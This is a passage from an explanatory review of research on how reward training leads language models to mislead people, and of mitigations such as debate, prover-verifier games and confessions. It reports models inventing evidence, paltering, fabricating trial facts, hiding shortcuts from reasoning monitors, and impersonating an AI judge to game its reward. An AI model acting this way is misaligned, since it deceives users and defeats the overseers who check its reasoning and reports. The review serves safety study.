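| **Evaluators' errors** | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| **False positive rate** | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

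Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators judged its reading answers less accurately than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rate's rise was not caused by the trained model failing on different questions.

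The model invented evidence even before RLHF, but its inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and they became more convincing after training. In one case, the model defended a wrong answer about academic journals with an invented quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so a quick check against the text would find the quoted words there. It also argued more consistently than the untrained version, which sometimes revealed its error by starting with a defense of one answer and ending with a defense of the other.

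The trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's typically failed the first one. On one problem, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, the kind of check that training had rewarded the model for passing.

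### What the reading model could not see

The reading results are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they first appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found two serious faults. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The language model did receive the passage, but it was shortened so much that about 86% to 88% of the examples examined lacked enough information to answer the question.

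If a model usually can't work out the right answer and its reward model can't recognise one, the main way for it to earn a higher reward is to sound more plausible. When Chandna and colleagues corrected the faults in one experiment, the reading task with the general reward, they found no evidence for the original claims.

The human judgements still show that training can make wrong arguments more convincing to people who have the whole passage but only three minutes to use it. But they don't show that this happens when the model and the reward model are both given the evidence. Chandna and colleagues dispute whether these experiments demonstrate the effect in a realistic setting, but not that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

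Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the choice of reward mattered, though the main reading experiments are still flawed.

Chandna and colleagues did not analyse the programming experiment. Neither of these two faults applies to it, because there was no passage and the reward came from running the program. It therefore remains the stronger result, but it is also narrower, because the training rewarded passing two simple tests rather than winning a person's approval. Those tests did match evaluators' judgements almost as well as the evaluators matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

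All the models were small models from 2023, with about seven billion parameters. Evaluators with more time or better tools might have caught more errors. Newer models might make fewer errors but give more convincing arguments for them.

### Telling customers what they hope to hear

An AI shop assistant that earns approval for good news may give good news whether or not it is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as 5G, but can see only the prices of three products. The assistant has more information about them. The researchers varied whether this information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left it unclear.

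One study compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| The assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| **The product has the feature** | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| **Unknown** | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| **The product lacks the feature** | 11.8% | 67.9% |

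The three situations were equally common in the test, so before training the assistant's information supported about 73% of its positive claims (87.5 out of 120.2). After training it supported only 39%, barely more than the 33% an assistant would get by always claiming the feature was there. Evaluators still gave the top rating to more than 80% of the trained model's responses.

Liang and colleagues also measured whether the model's claims followed its own estimate of the truth. They asked it a multiple-choice question about each feature and took the probability it gave to an answer as its internal belief. Their Bullshit Index, named after Frankfurt's concept, is:

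1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability the model assigns to a statement being true and whether it asserts the statement. Suppose a model assigns a 90% chance to each of 50 products having a feature, and a 10% chance to each of 50 others. If it claims the feature only for the first 50, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for 40 of the others, the correlation falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. If it lied by claiming the feature only for the second 50, the correlation would be −1 and the index would again be 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs.

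RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The model's claims became less closely tied to its beliefs, while its beliefs stayed closer to the information it had. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped being committed to reporting the truth, more than it had become confused about it.

They also counted four kinds of misleading language. Empty rhetoric sounds attractive but has no substance. Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement. Unverified claims lack evidence. The fourth kind is paltering, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. The table shows the reported increases after RLHF in the shop and in two other sets of tests.

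| | Shop | Advice from 100 kinds of AI assistant | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Empty rhetoric** | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| **Weasel words** | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| **Unverified claims** | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| **Paltering** | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |

The effects were much smaller outside the shop. An AI model did the labelling, and people who labelled a sample agreed with each other only slightly more than chance (0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is full agreement). The AI matched the majority label 70% to 90% of the time. Weasel words are an especially awkward category, because one of the paper's examples, "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases", is something an honest explainer might say if the studies are weak. The earlier figures on product features are more reliable, because it is easier to tell whether an assistant claimed that a phone supports 5G.

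Paltering also became more harmful. Before RLHF, paltering and unverified claims were associated with similarly large losses in how well customers' choices served them (0.49 and 0.58 on the paper's scale). After RLHF, the loss rose to 0.89 for paltering but hardly changed for unverified claims. Liang and colleagues did not assign the paltering at random, so part of this loss may come from the situations in which the model paltered. But a fact-checker who looked only for false statements would miss paltering, which had become the most harmful kind of misleading language in the test.

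### Rewarding changes in belief

Developers may also train a model to persuade, for example so that it can negotiate prices. The model is then rewarded for changing what the listener believes, regardless of what the listener thinks of the answer. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, using records of trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court.

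One AI model acted as the prosecutor and another as a juror. The prosecutor had three turns to argue for conviction from a fixed list of evidence, so anything it invented was easy to identify. After each turn, the juror gave a probability of conviction. The training rewarded the rise in this probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format, regardless of whether the arguments were true. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 trials and tested them on another 100.

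Both models became much more persuasive. When a juror started at a 10% probability of conviction, the models raised it to 59% and 47% before training, and both raised it to 96% afterward. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also misrepresented real evidence more often and put more direct pressure on the juror, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief".

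Prosecutor models used false information more often when they had trained with more sceptical jurors. False information appeared in 73% of test trials after training with jurors who started out 50% convinced, and in nearly all of them after training with jurors who started out 10% convinced. The models also used false information when persuading someone to view a house or follow nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do.

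The reward did not specifically favour dishonesty. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 conversations to see which of 42 strategies were associated with larger changes in belief, after allowing for the strength of each case. Misrepresentation, pressure and false information ranked among the most effective, but so did some legitimate methods, such as logical argument. Training could increase the use of whichever effective method the model found most easily, and when the case is weak, inventing a fact is easier than reasoning well from a limited list of facts.

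This experiment tests the honesty of the arguments, not the truth of the conclusion, because the prosecutor always argued for conviction. It also involved no human listeners. The same AI model played the juror and labelled the prosecutor's strategies, so a falsehood it could not recognise might go undetected in both roles. In tests with real people, the persuasion reward studied by Hackenburg and colleagues reduced accuracy by only about two percentage points. However, that method chose among a model's drafts, which is milder pressure than repeatedly retraining the model on its own successes.

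Further training on persuasive examples does not always make a model more persuasive either. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, such as whether to keep the penny. They first trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments, and finally to prefer the arguments that had changed readers' minds more.

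Imitation increased the change in readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model. Preference training, the final stage, added only 0.03, which could easily be chance. In contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that imitation hardly helped but selection by a reward model did. The final stage may have added little because it compared only existing arguments, whereas the Old Bailey models could generate new ones and receive a score for each. Dalmiere and colleagues' study shows that preference training can fail to increase persuasion, but it did not measure truthfulness, so it doesn't show how such training affects honesty.

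### Does the model recognise its own inventions?

A model that invents a claim may be deceiving, if it can tell that the evidence doesn't support the claim, or hallucinating, if it fails to recognise this. A developer could try to correct hallucination by improving the model's grasp of the evidence, but a deceptive model can already tell that its claim is unsupported.

Wei and colleagues tested for this by asking the models whether invented claims from different stages of training were true. One case was the 1804 trial of Francis Smith, who killed a man dressed in white during a ghost scare in Hammersmith. A model invented the claim that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. The researchers asked about such claims either by giving the model only the case and the evidence, or by having a judge interrupt the original argument and demand a truthful answer.

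The models recognised some inventions and accepted others as true, so both explanations seem to apply. Inventions from later in training were easier to recognise, which suggests they had become more blatant. But models from later in training were worse at recognising any given set of inventions. All the models made more mistakes when they answered in the role of prosecutor.

These answers don't fully distinguish the two explanations. A model that has learned to defend its case may call an invented claim true because a prosecutor would, even when the judge asks for honesty. The results also differ from the simulated shop, where training changed what the model claimed more than what it seemed to believe. The prosecutor had more to get wrong, because it had to keep track of a whole case, while the shop assistant had to report only one feature from a table.

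Recognising invented claims was not enough to stop the models from making them. After Wei and colleagues gave them extra training in spotting such claims, the models did so almost perfectly but used about as many dishonest or coercive strategies as before.

Reading a model's internal state may not reveal the problem either. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that checks a model's internal numbers for signs of deception. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a certain trigger, but did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. A model that learns from its rewards to write convincing but wrong programs may have no internal signal that resembles planned deception, so this kind of detector may fail on it.

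### Instructions, examples and penalties

Wei and colleagues also tried to keep the prosecutor honest. They described the permitted and forbidden strategies in its instructions, trained it first on 614 honest conversations, and deducted reward when it used a forbidden strategy. The conversations came either from the model itself or from a stronger one, GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows the reported reductions in forbidden strategies per trial.

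| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions, before persuasion training** | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| **Instructions and its own examples, before persuasion training** | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| **Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's examples, before persuasion training** | 45.1% | 16.4% |
| **Instructions and penalties, after training** | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| **Instructions, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and penalties, after training** | 72.1% | 60.5% |

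Instructions and examples helped at first, but the models soon returned to forbidden strategies when the reward still depended only on belief. They sometimes identified a strategy as forbidden in their written reasoning, then used it anyway.

Penalties lasted better because they changed what the training rewarded. Each kind of forbidden strategy reduced the prosecutor's reward by 0.3. With a juror who started at 10%, the most a prosecutor could gain was 0.9, so using three kinds would cancel the maximum gain. But the penalty applied only once for each kind, so a prosecutor lost 0.3 for the first invented fact and nothing for five more. This may help explain why penalties reduced coercion more than they reduced false or distorted claims.

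Training improved persuasion less when the models were pushed to be honest. In the original experiment, which had neither instructions nor penalties, training increased the change in the juror's belief by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. With instructions and penalties alone, the gains were only 27.3% and 26.0%. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples raised them to 31.0% and 48.5%, probably because the examples gave the models honest ways to persuade that they might not have found themselves.

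### How a penalty can teach silence

A penalty can backfire if it depends on what the model admits. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to pass a program's tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the written reasoning as well.

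Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results of a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Over the course of training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

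If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, the 26% rise would mean 126 at the end. It would have left about 11 unmentioned at the start and 46 at the end, roughly four times as many. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a similar run where training did not take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often.

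The formula from the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose a model makes an honest attempt 60% of the time, takes a shortcut and mentions it 35% of the time, and takes one without mentioning it 5% of the time. An honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, because it sometimes fails, and a shortcut earns 1. A penalty deducts 0.5. With β at 0.2, the results are:

| | Honest attempt | Shortcut, mentioned | Shortcut, unmentioned |
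|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| **After training without a penalty** | 17% | 73% | 10% |
| **After training with a penalty for every shortcut** | 71% | 25% | 4% |
| **After training with a penalty only for mentioned shortcuts** | 51% | 18% | 31% |

Honest attempts become more common when the penalty applies to every shortcut. When it applies only to shortcuts the model mentions, the model can avoid it either by giving up the shortcut, which loses 0.4, or by leaving out the admission, which loses nothing. Mentions then fall by about half, but shortcuts rise from 40% to 49%, and most go unmentioned. This penalty still prevents some shortcuts compared with no penalty, but it also removes the evidence a developer would use to find the rest.

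Penalising what models write in their reasoning creates an incentive to leave out admissions, so Google avoids doing it. Reward models that give hedged answers lower scores create the same incentive.

A model's reasoning can become misleading even when no penalty targets it specifically. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models on tasks that allowed shortcuts. When they added the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model, the models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This may be because the starting model's reasoning usually described genuine attempts, so continuing to describe them incurred little penalty, while taking the shortcut still earned the reward.

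## Can judging be arranged so that honest explanations win?

If training leads a model to leave things out, developers can reward a second model for pointing out the omissions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents through zero-sum debates against each other. The agents take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

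Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for an assigned answer that is as likely to be wrong as right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, a judge who can't check an answer evaluates a single explanation of it, and the explainer gains by convincing the judge. But RLHF doesn't assign wrong answers to a model, and the model may well be right more than half the time. Consultancy therefore represents RLHF that has gone badly wrong rather than its usual result.

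An opponent reduces what an explainer gains by misleading the judge. In the earlier model of overstatement, an explainer gains by overstating only if people seldom discover the error. The judge has to discover it herself in consultancy, but in debate the opponent gains by revealing it, so discovery becomes more likely without extra work for the judge. An opponent can also expose omissions. For example, a rival who had seen the second mechanic's records would bring up the eight rattles that the mechanic had traced to a timing chain but not mentioned.

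If two mechanics debate what is wrong with a car, the second has as much reason to invent an objection when the first is right as to point out a real mistake when the first is wrong. Debate therefore favours the truth only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and colleagues assume.

### One exchange, step by step

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, give an example of a debate about a short story that the debaters can read but the judge can't. The question is why a family is travelling together. One copy of a language model has to argue that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and another copy has to argue that they want to make money.

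Each writes an opening argument without seeing the other's. The first quotes a character called Reba, who expects to build a "good-sized community" and have many children. The second quotes Grampa, who boasts that he made a hundred million dollars and calls his relatives vultures waiting for him to die. The judge can see that both quotations are genuine.

Each debater then reads the other's opening and replies. The first debater points out that Grampa is airing a personal grievance, not explaining the family's journey. The second replies that Reba is talking about having children and never mentions a religious purpose. The judge reads all four speeches, picks an answer and gives a confidence between 50% and 100%.

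Either opening might have convinced a judge who read it alone, because each supports its answer with a real quotation. But both debaters claim more than their quotations prove, and in their replies each points out the other's overstatement to the judge.

In the version that Michael and colleagues used, the judge can also ask questions, and decides after each round whether to continue. Her score is:

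log₂(probability she gives the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

Before any deduction for extra rounds, a judge scores −1 if she stops when she is 50% sure and −0.15 if she stops when she is 90% sure of the right answer. She therefore does best by reporting her real confidence and continuing only while she expects to learn something. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability she gives his answer, so he loses one point each time that probability halves.

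### What debate does for human judges

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debating team, to argue and judge questions about stories that the judges had not read. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo argue similar questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. The table shows how often the human judges were right at the end.

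| | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| **Michael and colleagues** | 84% | 74% |
| **Khan and colleagues** | 88% | 78% |
| **Rahman and colleagues** | 70% | 60% |
| **Carro and colleagues** | 58% | 49% |

In every study, judges reached the right verdict more often with debate than with consultancy, by nine or ten percentage points. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, for example, judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies.

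In the oldest study, by Michael and colleagues, human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest side had not used the evidence well, which was the most common problem in those debates. Michael and colleagues therefore expect more skilled arguers to make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

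Their own test with GPT-4 showed no difference in accuracy between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%), partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues then made models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. With an AI judge, this made verdicts more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. The newer models in the conspiracy experiments were much better at arguing for false conclusions. That should make a lone adviser more dangerous, but it also helps the dishonest side of a debate.

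The ten-point lead also depends on consultants defending the wrong answer half the time. If judges in the first study were deceived by 40% of dishonest consultants and were right 74% of the time overall, they must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones. At those rates, judges would be as accurate with a single consultant as with a debate if the consultant defended the right answer about 86% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful where developers have little reason to trust the model's answers.

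Both story experiments also gave the honest side an unusual advantage, because the judge could rely on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without these quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story. In the COVID-19 experiment, the AI had reference sources to cite, but the 68 participants brought their own beliefs about the disease, with half holding mainstream views and half sceptical.

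Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultants were nevertheless more persuasive when they argued for the truth. They changed the minds of 75% of people who started with a wrong answer and heard the case for the right one, but only 51% of people who started with the right answer and heard the case for a wrong one. Consultancy still didn't improve accuracy overall because more people started with the right answer. Debate helped mainly by keeping people from abandoning right answers. Among people with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Among sceptics, debate's lead over consultancy was under five points and could be due to chance.

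Carro and colleagues made the task harder by ensuring that about half their participants held a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and consultancy again had no detectable effect. So debate can correct people who start out mistaken, but the final accuracy was still close to the 50% they would get by guessing. The percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could be chance. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not help.

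### Making room for doubt

These experiments test whether the true conclusion wins, not whether an honest explainer does. Debaters had to defend whatever answer they received, and none of them had a reason to admit doubt. When a debate simply rewards the winner, debaters who are honest about their uncertainty can be at a disadvantage. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) give the example of a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. If one debater says 98% and the other says 99.99%, the second will look better 98% of the time.

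Their solution is to score the stated probabilities instead of counting wins. With a logarithmic score like the one above, the overconfident debater beats the honest one by only 0.03 points when the claim is true, but loses by 7.6 points when it is false. On average, the honest debater scores 0.12 points higher. This removes the reward for dropping a hedge, but only if someone eventually determines whether the claim was true.

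### Training models to win debates

Arnesen and colleagues trained a small Llama model by having copies of it debate each other, with a version of GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The training rewarded debaters for raising the judge's confidence in their answers, without using the right answers. As the model got better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training the same model as a consultant also made it more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

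By the end of training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this figure varied so much that the drop was barely distinguishable from chance. Almost everything the consultant quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first. The debater's arguments also worked on a different AI judge, but the consultant's worked much less consistently, which suggests that the consultant had learned the weaknesses of one particular judge.

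Replying to the opponent seems to have mattered less than the theory of debate suggests. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge cases for both answers from consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. The table gives average accuracy over training.

| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **One consultant's case** | 68% |
| **Cases for both answers, judged separately and then combined** | 72% |
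| **Cases for both answers, side by side** | 75% |
| **A debate** | 77% |

Debate beat a single consultant by nine points, and seven of those points came from presenting a case for each answer. One-round debates, in which nobody could reply, produced verdicts just as accurate as two-round debates. Developers might therefore get much of the benefit by asking a model to argue for both answers.

### When the judge is an AI

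People can't judge millions of training debates, so developers would probably give most of that work to AI models. Carro and colleagues found that AI judges benefited much less from debate than people did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

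One explanation is that the larger models already had most of the facts, so a debate could add little and could still lead them to abandon a right answer. The judges in the story experiments did not have the facts beforehand. Small models may be too weak to evaluate the arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is moderate, although people were probably the furthest behind the debaters and still benefited.

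Using more judges did not solve the problem. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate and one disagreed with the other two, the dissenter gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. In panels of different models, the dissenter gave up right answers less often (19%) than wrong ones (26%), perhaps because those models did not share the same mistakes.

An AI judge's mistakes matter more in training, because the model it rewards can learn to exploit them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this with hard mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). One Gemini model wrote solutions, and a weaker one judged whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, a critic also argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of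 votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. It did this occasionally at first, but in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver maintained its accuracy. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

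Training did not make the critics honest, though. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but critics were rewarded only when the judge rejected a solution, and late in training they rarely conceded that a solution was correct. They raised the same objections as critics told to attack, including quibbles about wording. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made this weaker judge more reliable, but the solver used part of its reply to write in capital letters and make accusations.

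In early tests without a word limit, critics also wrote longer and longer objections until they won almost every time. This resembles the earlier finding that people are persuaded by a larger number of claims. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but leave little space to explain a subtle error. A similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss did not have the same success, and its critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Debate training also needs more steps to reach its best result, partly because only half of it teaches the model to solve problems.

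### When nobody can find the flaw

An honest debater may know that an opponent's argument is wrong but be unable to say where the error is. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated-argument problem.

They illustrate it with a 617-digit number called RSA-2048. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. A quick mathematical test shows that factors exist, so one of the two claims must be false. But to say which, the honest debater would have to know roughly where a factor lies. If she guesses, the dishonest debater can split the range again, and so on.

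Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why factors are hard to find. Dishonest physics arguments are harder to expose. The dishonest debater picks a relevant-sounding claim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if his answer is wrong, supports it with another such claim, and repeats the process without knowing where the error is himself.

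Checking a few steps of a long argument won't help a judge much. If one of 100 steps is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random will miss the error 90% of the time. She can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too, and a dishonest opponent can always claim that there must be a mistake somewhere. Small doubts about each step also add up, which can make a true argument look weak. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps, she should be only 74% sure that all of them hold.

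*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover then picks one claim and bets that its probability is too high or too low. The two repeat the process with that claim until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. The prover gains or loses according to how far off the probability was, and in which direction.

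Suppose an argument rests on ten claims, one of them is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points once in ten, so on average it gains nothing. But if all ten claims are true and the prover knows it, the same bet gains 0.1 points every time. The two arguments may look identical to the judge, but they now earn different scores. (This simplified version assumes that a person can settle the chosen claim directly.)

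The protocol has trouble with arguments that fail if any one step is wrong. If the conclusion needs all ten claims, an estimator can reject it by saying that exactly one claim is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, while each of its probabilities is off by only 10 points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this fragility with a number ρ, defined so that if each claim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. For the ten-claim argument, ρ is 10. For the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority.

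An honest prover is guaranteed an average score of at least 1 / ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters divide the argument. With five divisions, this minimum is about 1/4,000 if ρ is 4, and 1/1,000,000 if ρ is 10. A reward this small may be hard to learn from. The proof also allows the estimator at least eight times as much computing power for each additional claim per division, so the method suits arguments that split into only a few parts at a time.

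The prover must also be able to answer every smaller question that its argument raises, and people must judge the simplest ones correctly. The protocol rejects arguments that are too fragile, even true ones. This protects the judge from convoluted falsehoods, but an honest explainer loses when the only good argument for the truth is fragile. The original preprint had an error in its main theorem, which a July 2026 version fixed by changing the definition of stability. The result is a mathematical proof about ideal players, which real training may not produce.

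### Making explanations easier to check

Developers can also train a model to write explanations in which errors are easy to spot. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They alternated between training a small model, the verifier, to recognise correct solutions and training a larger one, the prover, to convince it. They told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and rewarded it most for correct, convincing solutions in the helpful role and for wrong, convincing ones in the sneaky role. The sneaky solutions then helped train the verifier to recognise errors.

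As the training went on, people with limited time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though no people took part in it. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones, whose errors had become more subtle. The method therefore trains the model to deceive well as well as to explain clearly, and it protects people only if developers release the model in its helpful role.

The model trained to write checkable solutions was also less accurate than one trained only to get the right answer, whose solutions people found hard to check. The checkable model did become more accurate than it had been at the start, and the gap narrowed in later rounds but did not close. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

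*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes using one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the final answer. The solver can then concentrate on accuracy. If its answer is wrong, an ideal rewriter would have no convincing way to present it, so the verifier would reject it.

Kirchner and colleagues' training, unlike debate, needs problems with known answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. Developers who have those answers could reward correctness directly, as Wen and colleagues did in one of their experiments. Kirchner and colleagues' method also teaches the prover to write explanations that people can check, which would matter most if the prover kept doing so on questions whose answers nobody knows.

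### Rewarding honesty separately

The approaches so far try to make an honest answer score better than a misleading one. A developer can instead leave the answer's score alone and separately reward the model for honestly reporting what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early test. After answering, the model writes a "confession" that reports any instructions it broke or shortcuts it took. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 mostly on ordinary tasks, but in 25% of cases trained it on its confession instead.

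The separation matters because a model penalized for the shortcuts it admits can learn to stop admitting them, as happened in Google's accidental experiment. Suppose an honest confession earns 1 point, a false denial earns 1 point if nobody notices, and a denial that the grader catches earns nothing. If the grader catches one false denial in five, denying earns 0.8 points on average, which is less than confessing earns. Even a weak grader is therefore enough, provided it seldom mistakes honest confessions for false ones. But if developers then deduct points from the answer whenever the model confesses, hiding the shortcut may again earn more points overall.

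Because an answer can score just as well as before, this arrangement sacrifices little approval, but it also doesn't directly discourage shortcuts or misleading answers. The main sacrifice is the training time spent on confessions instead of tasks. Developers have a better chance of finding shortcuts and misleading answers, but they still have to correct the behaviour without discouraging confession.

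A model also can't confess to an error it doesn't recognise. The prosecutor models that Wei and colleagues trained accepted some of their own inventions as true, and would presumably have left those out of a confession. And the model confesses only when asked, so a user who reads only the answer sees the same persuasive explanation as before.
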